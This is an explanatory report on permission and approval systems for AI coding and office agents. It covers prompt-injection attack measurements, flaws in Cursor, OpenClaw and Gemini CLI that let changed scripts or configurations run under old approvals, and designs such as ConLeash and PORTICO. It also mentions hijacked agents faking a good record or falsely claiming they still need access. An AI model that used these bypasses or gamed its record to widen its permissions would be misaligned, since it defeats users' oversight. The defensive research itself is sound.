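Reviewers can repeat the researchers' check on a small scale without reading source code. They can give lasting approval to one harmless action, then change the recipient, file, project and session one at a time to see which changes bring the approval prompt back. Codex also has a command that reports how a set of rules would treat a given action. Its rules can include examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules.

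### How exposure grows with use

To measure what stored approvals add up to, Zhang and colleagues defined an exposure score. They take the future actions that would need approval on a fresh install and calculate what share of them the agent now allows without asking. In symbols, the exposure after *h* tasks is

Pr[ M(G_h, a) = allow | M(G_0, a) ≠ allow ]

where *a* is a future action, G_h is the set of grants stored after *h* tasks, G_0 is the empty set on a fresh install, and M is the harness's decision. If 100 future actions would need approval on a fresh install and the agent now allows 12 of them silently, the exposure is 0.12. Actions that never needed approval don't count.

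The researchers built up grants from ordinary tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They then tested the grants on other actions from the benchmark, measuring the share of those originally needing approval that would no longer prompt the user. Goose reached 1.00 after a single task. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. Codex reached only 0.12 after 64 tasks, and OpenCode 0.11.

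Goose's result depends partly on the workload. Nearly every action in a command-line benchmark goes through the shell, so a single approval for the shell covers nearly all of them. An agent with fifty small tools would accumulate permission more slowly under the same design. The similar scores for Codex and OpenCode also show that the type of matching doesn't determine exposure by itself. A remembered approval adds little exposure if no later command matches it, whether it covers a prefix or an exact command.

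Exposure also measures convenience. The test actions came from legitimate tasks, so a score of 0.84 means that a Gemini CLI user would avoid 84% of the prompts they would otherwise see. A Codex user would still see 88% of them after 64 tasks, and that many prompts cause fatigue. The score doesn't show whether skipping a prompt is useful or dangerous, so Zhang and colleagues also tested what stored approvals do during an attack.

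### What happens when an agent is under attack

The attacks used prompt injection, which puts malicious instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The researchers took 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and ran them with six language models. Before each attack, the simulated user had completed between 0 and 64 harmless tasks, and the agent had kept the approvals from them. Each approval applied to a whole tool, as in Goose. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful action ran without a new approval prompt and achieved the attacker's goal.

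The success rate is the product of three others: how often the model tries the harmful action, how often the harness lets an attempt run without asking, and how often an action that runs achieves its goal. For GPT-4.1 they came out as follows:

| Earlier tasks | Model attempts the action | Attempt runs without a prompt | Action that runs achieves the goal | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
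| 0 | 36.8% | 0% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 39.3% | 17.3% | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 17.5% |
| 64 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |

Almost all of the growth comes from the harness. The model doesn't receive the list of grants, so it can't directly detect that more actions are now allowed. Its only information about permissions comes from whether an action runs or the harness blocks it. The harness checks the list every time, and in this test the list could only grow, so an action that needed approval after eight tasks might not need it after sixteen, but never the reverse.

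Harmful attempts by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 90.3% of cases to 47.6%, while its overall success rate rose from zero to 35.1%. Zhang and colleagues don't interpret the fall as a change in the model's tendencies, because a blocked action can change what happens in the rest of the run. But the two results together show that an agent can become more dangerous even while its model makes fewer harmful attempts.

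Attacks on two models almost never succeeded, whatever the length of history. Claude Sonnet 5 made one harmful attempt in the 508 cases at each length, and it never succeeded. Llama 3.3 70B made attempts in about 3% of cases, and few of those that ran achieved their goal, which may partly reflect limited skill with tools. By 64 tasks, the harness let every attempt by either model run without a permission prompt, so stored approvals had removed the protection for these agents too. Only the models' own behaviour kept successful attacks rare.

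### How much narrower matching helps

Zhang and colleagues then used the same 64 tasks and changed only how much each approval covered. A tool-level rule permits any use of the same operation, such as sending email. A scope-level rule also requires the recipient or web address to be in the same wider group, such as an email domain or host name. An exact-resource rule requires the same recipient, account or file. Under a task-scoped rule, an approval doesn't carry over to the next task.

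| Model | Tool-level | Scope-level | Exact-resource | Task-scoped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Switching from tool-level to exact-resource rules eliminated about 90% of successful attacks against the four vulnerable models. Some still succeeded because an exact-resource rule specifies who or what an action affects, but not why the user approved it. After a user approves one email to a customer, the rule also allows later emails to the same address, even if one contains the whole customer ledger.

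The zeros for task-scoped rules follow largely from how AgentDojo defines an attack. In every case, the harmful action lies outside the user's current task, and a task-scoped rule permits only what that task requires. The column also tests only the scoping part of PAuth, a research system for task-scoped permission. Progent, a similar system, allowed attacks to succeed in at most 0.9% of cases. Both systems lose some or all of the convenience of remembered approvals, because users must approve legitimate actions again in the next task.

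The experiment has other limits. Zhang and colleagues wrapped a simulated permission layer around AgentDojo's tools, so the results apply to types of rule, not to the products that use them. The researchers took the earlier tasks from the same benchmark and didn't choose them to match the later attack, which makes the comparison fair. But benchmark tasks share a limited set of tools, so they may build up useful permissions faster than a real person's work would. Several of the models were also well behind the best available in late 2026.

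The starting point of zero is also artificial, because the harness blocked every harmful action that lacked permission, as if the user refused each time. In the earlier experiment with 34 participants, people let through about 40% of the actions that exceeded their instructions. Losing a prompt therefore removes less protection in practice than it does in these figures.

### Live tests on three products

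Zhang and colleagues also ran 55 live cases on the permission systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. In each case, the approved action stayed the same, but something it depended on, such as the contents of a script, had changed. A case counted as a success if the changed version ran without a permission prompt and left a harmless marker file. They repeated each case five times with stored approvals and five times without.

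Stored approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three products. They had an effect in four of the five types of case for Goose and three for Gemini CLI, but made little difference for Codex. The products rank in the same order on exposure scores. In the two cases that changed the contents of a file, the rate rose by 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose. Those figures are imprecise because they come from only two cases, but they show that even a prefix rule can permit something quite different from what the user approved.

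The average doesn't estimate how often this happens to real users, because the researchers kept only the 55 of 133 combinations of task and change in which the change had a visible effect and the original command still worked. As in the simulated tests, they also refused permission whenever an agent without stored approvals asked for it. The live cases still show the limit of narrower wording, since no pattern can detect a change that leaves the command's text unchanged.

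### ConLeash: asking about boundaries instead of tools

Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that stores the boundary of an approved action instead of its name or text. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and handles each call as follows:

1. A language model describes the call by four features: where its input comes from, where its output goes, whether the data is sensitive, and what effects it has, such as reading, writing, deleting or running code.
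2. ConLeash blocks the call if it breaks a prohibition that the user has set, such as "never send files outside this project to external recipients". No approval can override these.
3. It checks whether the call lies inside a boundary that the user has already approved. If so, the call runs without a prompt.
4. If not, ConLeash asks the user and offers several boundaries of different widths. It saves the one the user picks for later calls.

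The containment check in step 3 requires the new call to fit on every feature at once. If the new call has input scope *i*, output destination *o*, sensitivity *s* and effects *E*, and the approved boundary has *i′*, *o′*, *s′* and *E′*, the call may run only if

i ⊑ i′ and o ⊑ o′ and s ⊆ s′ and E ⊆ E′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is narrower than its folder, which is narrower than the whole computer. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in a sales folder:

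| New call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read another price list in the folder | Runs | It fits on all four features |
| Search the user's home folder | Asks | The input scope is broader |
| Read a file of passwords in the sales folder | Asks | The data is sensitive |
| Delete an old price list | Asks | The approval covered reading, not deleting |

A rule for the whole file tool might allow all four. When boundaries with different decisions overlap, the most specific one applies. If the most specific boundaries conflict, ConLeash asks the user.

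In ConLeash, a boundary widens only when the user chooses a wider one. After a request to read one source file, the options might be that file, its folder, or the whole source directory. Choosing a bigger folder doesn't add permission to delete anything, because ConLeash widens each feature separately. Permissions can still drift this way, but the user can see and choose each step.

ConLeash also tracks sensitive data across calls. If the agent compresses a confidential file and then tries to email the archive, the archive counts as sensitive too. Ordinary approvals offer weak protection in this case, because a user can reasonably approve reading files and sending email separately without wanting the agent to email those files.

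### How well ConLeash works

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 3,538 tool calls in 984 simulated sessions across 13 MCP servers. It made the right decision for 98.2% of calls, let 98.3% of harmless ones through without a prompt, and caught 99.4% of those that needed a prompt or a block. Errors add up over a session, so ConLeash handled every call correctly in 96.1% of sessions that used one server and 82.6% of those that used several.

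These scores mostly show that ConLeash applies its own definitions consistently. A language model wrote the sessions, the researchers reviewed them, and the correct answers came from simulating the same procedure ConLeash follows. A high score therefore means that the system usually describes calls correctly, but users might still draw the boundaries in different places.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. Again using their own definition of a boundary, they identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved, and ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%). "Always allow" for a tool or server could not catch any, because neither setting checks a call's inputs. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it doesn't compare actions with a boundary from an earlier approval, and they describe it as complementary to ConLeash. They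 don't report how many unnecessary prompts ConLeash would have added in these sessions.

Sixteen people then tried ConLeash and a conventional prompt with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". Before the study, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3% with the conventional prompt. With ConLeash, earlier approvals then covered 41.9% of tool calls. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash.

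This suggests that people want to save approvals but dislike how much "always allow" permits. Participants' median confidence that later actions would stay within what they intended was 5 out of 5 with ConLeash and 3 with the conventional prompt. With ConLeash, each lasting approval covers less, but users end up with more of them to review. The reported results cover what participants chose and how they felt, not how often they refused the four escalations built into the tasks. One of the researchers was on a video call with them throughout, which may have made them more attentive or more generous in their ratings.

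ConLeash also has technical weaknesses. If the language model misdescribes a call, the check that follows will consistently give the wrong answer. Describing a call took 4.69 seconds on average, while the check took about 8 milliseconds, so a practical version would have to prepare many of the descriptions in advance or reuse them. ConLeash also can't express time limits such as "allow for today".

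How well ConLeash enforces a prohibition depends on how the user words it. Participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash converted and enforced 45. "Don't touch my photos" was too vague. In the benchmark, ConLeash also struggled with a ban on inviting outsiders to meetings, because its rules couldn't distinguish an organisation's own email domain from others.

### What "always allow" should have meant on day 3

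On day 3 of the invoice case, the user sees a prompt for another reminder and picks "always allow". The email tool is a connector, so in many products the rule would cover the whole tool. Here is what the same click would permit under other designs:

| What the rule keeps | What the agent can send without asking |
|---|---|
| The email tool | Any message to anyone, with any attachment |
| The recipient's domain | Any message to anyone at the customer's company |
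| The recipient's address | Any message to this customer |
| The exact message | The same reminder again |
| A boundary like ConLeash's, narrowed to this address | Messages to this customer that contain no sensitive data |

A domain rule is reasonable for a customer with its own company address. If the customer uses a public email service, though, the rule covers everyone else on that service. The exact-message rule is close to useless because it only permits sending the same message again, which nobody wants. ConLeash's general categories would also be too coarse without the customer's address, since they put every outside recipient in the same class.

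The user probably meant that the agent may send the standard reminder about an overdue invoice to whichever contact is named on that invoice. None of these rules quite matches that. A rule that stores one address is too narrow to cover the next customer, and a rule that stores only the tool is far too broad.

The designer can solve this by restricting the earlier sending tool further, so that it sends only invoice reminders. It would take an invoice number as its only input, look up the contact, check that the invoice is unpaid, and fill in a fixed text. "Always allow" would then be fairly safe even in a product that remembers only tool names, because the tool can't do much. This is often easier than building a harness that can interpret every possible email. The agent couldn't adapt the wording, however, so an unusual case, such as a customer who disputes the bill, would need a draft and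 a separate approval.

Even the narrow tool could send the same customer a reminder every morning. Its designer should limit how often it writes about the same invoice and state that limit in the prompt: "Send the standard reminder for any overdue invoice to the contact on that invoice, at most once every 14 days." A user who reads that sentence on day 3 knows what they are agreeing to, and a colleague who finds the rule later can tell what it was for.

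## Checking that an approval still fits the circumstances

Even the narrow rule for standard reminders depends on facts it doesn't record. When the user approved it, a particular model was running the agent, the sending tool worked in a particular way, and the addresses came from the firm's own accounts. If one of those facts changes, the harness still finds a matching rule, and the agent may do something the user never considered.

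Zhang and colleagues call stored consent "lossily compiled" for this reason. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a similar loss outside the harness, where a decision to send one summary to Alice becomes a credential that can send any email.

### The same command with a different effect

Suppose the user gives lasting approval to "python3 report.py", which runs a small script that lists overdue invoices. The live tests by Zhang and colleagues covered five things that can change while a command's text stays the same:

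- the program that starts when the agent types "python3"
- the contents of the script
- a library that the script loads
- a configuration file that affects how the command runs
- the folder in which the agent looks for "report.py".

The harness can detect changes to an approved script by storing a hash of the script with the approval. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. The harness recalculates the hash before each run and, if it differs from the stored one, asks the user for approval again.

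Doing this for every kind of script is difficult. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands on the user's machine. GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026) reports that someone could get approval to run a shell script, rewrite the script, and have OpenClaw run the new contents under the old approval. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), an advisory dated one day later, describes the same gap for some other programs that run scripts. Corgea's *OpenClaw Node system.run approval context-binding weakness in approval-enabled host=node flows* describes a related flaw in some uncommon set-ups, where a caller could reuse an approved request with different environment variables (settings that a program receives when it starts).

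Neither script flaw required an "always allow" rule. The script could change between a single approval and the approved action, so a harness needs to check that the approval still fits the circumstances even if it never saves approvals for reuse.

### Tools that change after approval

A connector's configuration file can name a program for the agent's software to start on the user's computer. Cursor used to ask for approval when it first found such an entry and trust that entry afterward. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied this trust to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit the file could therefore replace an approved, harmless program with a harmful one, and Cursor would run it without asking again.

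The file is often in a repository that a whole team can edit, so someone else may change the entry after it is approved. GitHub's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected and version 1.3 as fixed. When Charikov and colleagues tested the new version, even adding a space to the configuration triggered another approval prompt.

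Comparing the whole entry is simple and detects any edit to the entry itself, but not a change to the program it names. If an entry launches "server.py", someone could rewrite that file without changing the configuration. To detect that, the harness would also need to check the program's contents.

Tools that run on someone else's server are harder to check. Wei and Xiong note that a tool's behavior can change while its name and inputs stay the same, and they recommend checking it again whenever its version changes. This works only if the tool's owner reports new versions. For a remote email tool, the designer should also limit what any version can do, for example by giving it a credential that can't read the rest of the mailbox.

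### Rules that apply in the wrong place

Zhang and colleagues found that the Codex rules described earlier apply in every project because the saved rule leaves out the project, the task and the reason for the approval. In their example, the rule covers every command that starts with "python3". A user might approve it while working on their own scripts, and it would then also apply in a repository they downloaded from a stranger.

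The researchers also found that Codex's sandbox blocked a harmless attempt to write a file outside the project folder, but that the same write succeeded in the mode Codex selects after a saved rule matches. They tested these steps separately and did not run a complete attack through the product's interface.

According to OpenAI, Codex loads rules that come from the project itself only if the user has trusted the project. Someone who writes a rule by hand can add a justification, which Codex may show in its prompts. A note such as "needed for the March invoice report" would help whoever finds the rule in June decide whether to keep it.

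Google's agent had a related problem when it ran unattended. GitHub's *Gemini CLI* (2026), an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10, explains that the agent automatically trusted whatever folder it was working in. Software teams use unattended runs to review code that outsiders submit, so an outsider could include settings in a submission that made the agent's machine run harmful code.

The advisory also describes a rule that stopped working properly in a different mode. A user could restrict the agent to one shell command, "echo", which only prints text. In the mode that approves actions automatically, Gemini CLI ignored which command the rule named and allowed every shell command, even though nobody had edited the rule.

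Version 0.39.1 fixed both problems. Unattended jobs now need an explicit setting before Gemini CLI trusts the folder, and GitHub warns that some existing jobs may fail silently until their owners update the allowlist. Teams that handle only trusted contributors' work can set the folder to trusted in advance. But this setting is also a standing permission, and it will still apply if the project later accepts public contributions.

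*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) offers two design rules that would help in such cases. Project files should grant nothing until a person trusts the folder, and the harness should keep standing grants out of the model's reach. Joshi found that both rules held in a harness Joshi had built, but no second person rated it. Reviewers can test the first rule on any product by putting an allow rule in a new project folder and opening the folder. The allow rule should have no effect until they choose to trust the folder.

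### A different model or a new stage of the task

Switching models can make an old grant much more dangerous, because some models attempt harmful actions far more often than others, as the attack tests in the previous section showed. An organisation that had no trouble with a resistant model might credit its choice of grants, then switch to a cheaper model and find that the grants had offered little protection.

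The model may also change without the user deciding to switch. Joshi lists backup models among the things a harness has to manage, and Zhang and Zhang note that a provider may change a hosted model without making the change visible. A harness can record the model's name with each grant, but the same name may later refer to a different model.

Asking for approval again after every model update would be excessive for most work, and Zhang and Zhang don't call for it. A reasonable policy is to keep approvals through minor updates but suspend those for irreversible actions when the provider changes or a much weaker model takes over. The invoice agent could keep drafting reminders under a backup model and leave them for a person to send.

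The move from drafting to sending is harder for a harness to detect, because the agent itself hasn't changed. If the user gives the agent lasting permission to use an email tool while it is only preparing drafts, and the same tool also sends messages, the permission covers both. With separate tools for drafting and sending, the harness can request separate approval for sending, which has different consequences.

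### An earlier version of the problem on phones

Android had a similar problem after 2015, when it began prompting users for many permissions the first time an app needed them and then saved their answers. A person might share their location while looking at a map, and the app could later read it in the background.

In *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied the permission decisions of 131 people using their own phones. They built a system that looked for changes in circumstances and asked the user only when it was unsure what they would decide. It predicted 96.8% of decisions correctly and made about a quarter as many errors as a system that asks only at first use.

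The result supports rechecking circumstances and suggests that a system can do so without asking the user every time. But a system for agents would have to track many more circumstances, because an agent can write a new script or change its plan mid-job, while a phone app's code and permission list are fairly stable between updates.

### A ceiling and a list of survivable changes

Zhang and Zhang propose a general way to decide whether an old grant still applies, which they call authorization continuity. Their model describes permissions as sets of effects. An effect is something that happens to a particular resource, such as an email reaching a customer or a change to a file. When the user gives a grant, it fixes three things:

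- An effect ceiling, *B*, which is everything the grant could ever permit.
- An initial active authority, P₀, which is the part of *B* that the agent may use at the start.
- A list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive. Zhang and Zhang call this the transition envelope.

A monitor outside the agent's control enforces the grant. For the invoice agent, *B* might include reading invoices, drafting reminders, and sending the standard reminder to the contact on an overdue invoice. P₀ might include only reading and drafting. The grant might remain valid after corrections to the reminder text and minor model updates, but not after the agent gets a new connector.

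As the work continues, the harness can propose a different active authority. The monitor applies this formula:

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B

P_t is the authority in force at time *t*, P_t^prop is the authority the harness proposes, and ∩ keeps only what appears in both sets. If the harness proposes reading, drafting, sending reminders and making payments, the monitor removes payments because they are outside *B*. Sending reminders is inside *B*, but it would widen the current permission, so the monitor also requires the evidence the user specified in advance, such as a manager's approval of ten drafts. The harness can always narrow the permission without evidence.

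The monitor also checks every change since the grant began against the list. If a change falls outside the list, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is well within *B*. In the invoice case, the payments connector added on day 30 looked harmless but gave the weekly job access to payments. The monitor would suspend the reminder grant until someone had considered the grant and the connector together.

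Zhang and Zhang keep the ceiling and the list separate because each catches cases that the other misses. The ceiling might miss a switch to a new model provider, because the possible effects could stay the same even though the user never assessed the new agent. A change that the list allows might still lead the agent to request something above the ceiling.

### Why effects stay within the ceiling

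The proof compares what an action appears to do with what it actually does. For an action *a*, Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor finds in the request. Eff(S_t, a) is the set of effects that the action really has, given the state S_t of the agent and its surroundings at that moment. For every action the monitor allows,

Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

Reading from left to right:

1. The real effects are all in the request, because the model assumes that the monitor never underestimates an action.
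2. The requested effects are all in the active authority, because the monitor blocks any action for which this is false.
3. The active authority is inside the ceiling, because the monitor has removed everything else.

The real effects of an allowed action are therefore inside *B*. If the agent can cause protected effects only through allowed actions, all its protected effects are inside *B* too. When a user has issued several grants, every effect falls within the ceiling of at least one grant.

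The logic is short because the assumptions do most of the work. Zhang and Zhang need four of them:

- Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor. If a script can contact the email service directly, the ceiling doesn't limit what it sends.
- The monitor has to recognise everything an action could do. If it sees "send reminder" but misses an attached customer ledger, the first step of the proof fails.
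- All active permissions, including those of helper agents, have to stay within a ceiling that the user issued.
- The agent must not be able to alter the monitor. The agents that Pirch and colleagues tested would have trouble meeting this condition.

Zhang and Zhang show how data can leave a user's computer when the monitor's information is out of date. A coding agent has permission to run tests on the computer, and its harness then loads a new network tool without informing the monitor. The agent configures the tests to send their output through that tool. The monitor allows this as an ordinary request to run tests, and the data leaves the computer. The agent can repeat this any number of times, even though the monitor applies its rules correctly each time.

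The proof limits individual effects but doesn't track information that passes from one to another. If *B* allows the agent to read the ledger and to write and send emails, the agent could put details from the ledger in an email. The proof also doesn't show that an action serves the user's purpose or that the user chose a sensible ceiling. It holds even if the ceiling includes every effect, in which case it gives no protection.

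The list of survivable changes can allow harmful combinations. A grant might permit new software libraries and edits to configuration files, which are harmless separately but could together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and consider it the main problem their model leaves open. The model offers a precise way to specify permissions, but they haven't tested it in a working product, so they have no evidence of how often it would prevent harm.

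### Six kinds of change and how to respond

To help designers decide what a monitor should look for, Zhang and Zhang sort changes into six classes:

| Class | Examples | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Control state | A new model, instruction, skill or lasting memory | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Capability | A new tool or credential, wider file access, or a tool that works differently | Work out again what the agent can affect, then narrow its permission or request a specific new one |
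| Delegation | A new helper agent or remote planner | Give it only the authority that its part of the job needs |
| Task or phase | A move from drafting to sending, or from testing to publishing | Limit permission to the current stage and require an explicit step to enter the next |
| Trust context | Text from an email, web page or file becomes a lasting instruction | Record where it came from, restrict what the agent can save, and review it before high-impact actions |
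| Enforcement | A change to the approval rules, sandbox, logs or means of undoing an action | Stop, and require an update from outside the agent's control |

The classes overlap. For instance, a saved email that becomes an instruction changes both the trust context and the control state. The response also depends on the grant, so the agent may not need to ask again about a new tool if the user has already agreed to that kind of change.

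A change in trust context is especially easy to miss because the model and the list of tools can look the same. Suppose a customer's email tells the agent to use a new address for all future invoices, and the agent saves this in its memory. The next reminder still goes to "the customer", but a stranger may have chosen the address. The sending tool should take addresses from the accounts, and changing an address there should need its own approval.

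None of the six classes quite covers day 90 of the invoice case, when the user changes jobs. In an organisation, a designer could add the user's role to the recorded circumstances and have the system suspend the grant when the staff directory shows that the role has changed.

### What a good record can earn

An owner can reasonably give an agent more freedom after it has done a job well. If the invoice agent has drafted fifty reminders that needed no corrections, its owner has some reason to let it send the next one. But the upper limit on its permissions has to stay fixed, because much of that record comes from the agent itself. Someone who hijacks the agent could have it behave well until it qualifies for wider permission.

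Zhang and Zhang therefore treat a good record as evidence of reliability, which can help decide how much of *B* the agent may use. If that evidence turns out to be worthless, the agent still cannot exceed *B*. This suggests that whoever sets the ceiling should include only effects they could accept even if the agent had faked its whole record. Sending reminders to existing customers might qualify, but issuing refunds probably would not.

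An organisation can get a stricter guarantee below the ceiling if part of the evidence comes from a source the agent can't influence. A manager's signature or an independent audit could qualify if the agent can't forge it, but a count of successful tasks usually wouldn't.

Earned permission also tends to grow, because an agent keeps its record of fifty good drafts. Zhang and Zhang recommend letting parts of the agent's active authority expire when it hasn't used them for a while or when a new stage of the task begins. This reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes, but a hijacked agent could earn the permission back in the same way.

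### What each extra check costs

The more circumstances an approval depends on, the more often the harness will have to ask again. It could compare the agent's entire state, byte by byte, with the state the user approved. Zhang and Zhang point out that this would detect every change but reject many harmless ones. A harness that checks only the list of tools would ask much less often, but it would miss a poisoned memory, a weakened sandbox and the move from drafting to sending.

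The number of extra prompts depends mostly on how often a circumstance changes for harmless reasons. A connector's configuration may change only a few times a year, so Cursor's strict comparison rarely interrupts most users. But a programmer may edit the same script twenty times in an afternoon, and if each edit triggered a prompt, they would soon start approving without reading or add a wildcard rule. The harness could prompt only when the edit came from the agent or a downloaded update, but it would need a reliable record of who or what made each change.

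Nobody has worked out the smallest set of circumstances a system must check to keep approvals safe. Zhang and colleagues leave that question to future work, and the answer probably differs between a script, a mailbox and a payment service. Zhang and Zhang suggest that researchers measure the number of unauthorised effects, how often harmless changes suspend a grant, and how often users have to give permission again. Without those figures, designers have to estimate whether a new check would prevent more harm than the fatigue from extra requests would cause.

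Until better evidence exists, a harness can reasonably start by tying every lasting grant to the project, the tool's definition and the enforcement settings. These are fairly easy to compare and seldom change by accident. For actions that are hard to undo, the harness should also check the contents of any script, the model provider, the stage of the task and the source of the recipient's address. A grant that only lets the agent read ordinary files in one folder doesn't need most of these additional checks.

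Reviewers can look for signs that the harness prompts for renewed approval too often or too rarely. If users approve every prompt that follows a software update, the harness is probably prompting them about changes that don't matter. If nobody has seen a renewed prompt in a year, despite new models and connectors, the harness may not be checking circumstances at all.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that when the harness asks for approval again, it show the user what has changed. On day 30, for example, the invoice user could see the prompt "You have added a payments connector since you approved these reminders. Should the reminder job be able to use it?" The user could then refuse the new access and let the reminders continue. Repeating "Allow the agent to send reminders?" would not alert the user to the new connector.

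## Ending a permission when its task ends

The end of a task is the most predictable change a harness can watch for, but few systems act on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and state, found that only 72 dealt with authority. It found many ways to grant and check permission but almost none to revoke it or let it expire.

A harness can end a grant at five different points:

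| When the grant ends | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| After one use | One email or payment | An approval that nobody uses stays open, and an unclear result may tempt the agent to try again |
| After a set time | Short jobs of predictable length | The timer runs out mid-task, or keeps running after the task |
| When the session ends | Work that a person is watching | The user reopens the session weeks later, or never closes it |
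| When the task ends | Jobs with a clear finish | The harness misjudges the finish, or the task has none |
| After a period of disuse | Grants that people have forgotten | An unwanted job that keeps running counts as use |

Timers are the easiest method to build, but the right time limit is hard to choose. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro tested permits that a program had to use within a fixed time. When sixteen workers shared one program, almost no request finished within a 100-millisecond limit, because the typical delay was 342 milliseconds. With a ten-second limit, every request finished as long as the workers were changing different things, but each unused permit also stayed valid for longer. An agent's tasks vary far more in duration than these requests did, especially if the agent has to wait for a person.

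The harness should also use its own clock to check whether a permission has expired. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of command-line agents, found that all three agents it tested accepted a time supplied by a tool. If the model decides whether a permission has expired, a false time could leave the permission active after it should have expired.

Ending a permission with the session works only if reopening the session doesn't restore the permission. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes work that can pause and resume from authority that persists after the original interaction. Being able to resume work doesn't justify keeping the authority, so a harness can restore the conversation without restoring the permissions granted in it. *Ring-0 by Default* found that a resumed session did not inherit its old permission mode, but a scheduled task survived.

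### One-time permissions and automatic resets on Android

Phones already apply two of these rules. Since Android 11, prompts for location, microphone and camera access have included an "Only this time" option that grants temporary permission, according to Android Developers, Google's documentation site. But "this time" turned out to be hard to define. The Next Web (2020) reported that in a preview version, an app seemed to keep the permission while it ran a foreground service, which continues working with the user's knowledge after they leave the app.

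CommonsWare's *Android R One-Time Permission Expiration Sometimes Kills Alarms, Jobs, More* (2020) describes tests in which an app without such a service lost its permission after less than a minute in the background. Sometimes Android also cancelled the app's alarms and scheduled jobs, much as if the user had forced the app to stop. An agent's harness should end a permission without stopping unrelated work. For example, an agent whose permission to send email runs out should still be able to finish a calculation that doesn't need email.

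Android 11 also began to reset sensitive permissions for apps that had not been used for a few months, as if the user had chosen "Deny". Google explained in the Android Developers Blog (2021) that people with dozens of apps find it hard to keep track of what they have allowed. It extended the feature to billions more devices from December 2021. A company spokesperson told The Register (2021) that "a few months" was deliberately vague, so that nobody could game the limit. The owner of one Android 12 phone reported in billauer.co.il's *Android 12* that the limit was set to 90 days.

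Android's current rule applies when the user doesn't interact with an app for a few months, according to Android Developers' *App hibernation*. If the app's own activity counted as use, the permissions for a job that ran every week would never expire. An agent's harness should likewise measure inactivity from the last time a person opened, answered or reviewed the job.

Even then, a limit based on disuse takes effect slowly. If the invoice user last interacted with the agent on day 30, when they added the payments connector, a 90-day limit would stop the reminders on day 120, a month after they changed jobs. Exemptions could weaken the rule further. The Android Open Source Project lets developers ask users to exempt an app, and The Register gives the example of a child safety app that might need this because it works mainly in the background. The same argument could apply to most scheduled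 agents, so an exemption for an agent should have a named owner and its own end date.

### How PORTICO closes a permission

PORTICO, the system Santos-Grueiro built for *Lingering Authority*, withdraws access when a subtask ends. It sits between a coding agent and its tools and follows a contract, a file someone prepares before the task. The contract lists what the agent can use at the start, what it may request, what it may never have, and which events end each extra permission.

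In the main example, the agent has to carry an optional timeout setting from one file, "api.py", into another, "serialization.py":

1. The agent starts with access to "api.py", its tests and the command that runs them.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses because the contract forbids them.
3. It requests access to "serialization.py". The contract allows this request, so PORTICO issues a grant with numbered handles, such as "g0001:r1". Each handle covers one file and particular kinds of access, and the agent can use it from its next turn.
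4. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO started the tests itself, so it can trust the result, and it closes the grant.
6. The handles disappear from the agent's options, while its original access to "api.py" remains.
7. The agent tries an old handle. PORTICO rejects it before anything happens, because the grant behind it has closed.

The rule has a short formal version. Let V_t be the set of permissions the agent can use at turn *t*, and let *c* be its first turn after the closing event. For a temporary permission α,

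α ∉ V_t for every t ≥ c

In PORTICO, the agent can regain access to the same file only through a new grant with new handles. The new grant requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new stage of work.

PORTICO relies only on events from outside the model to decide whether to close or extend a grant, such as a test result, a change of workflow stage, or a person's decision. It doesn't accept the agent's own statement that a subtask is or isn't complete, because a hijacked agent would have reason to claim it still needed access. Closing the grant doesn't erase the agent's memory, so the agent may still know the name and contents of a file it had access to.

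### What the comparison shows

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of withdrawing grants by comparing PORTICO with a system that had the same starting permissions and issued the same grants at the same turns, but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs without going outside the contract. When the agent then tried to reuse its temporary access, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts and the other system permitted all ten. In six further cases, the agent attempted a forbidden write through an old handle. PORTICO carried out none of these writes, and the other system carried out all six.

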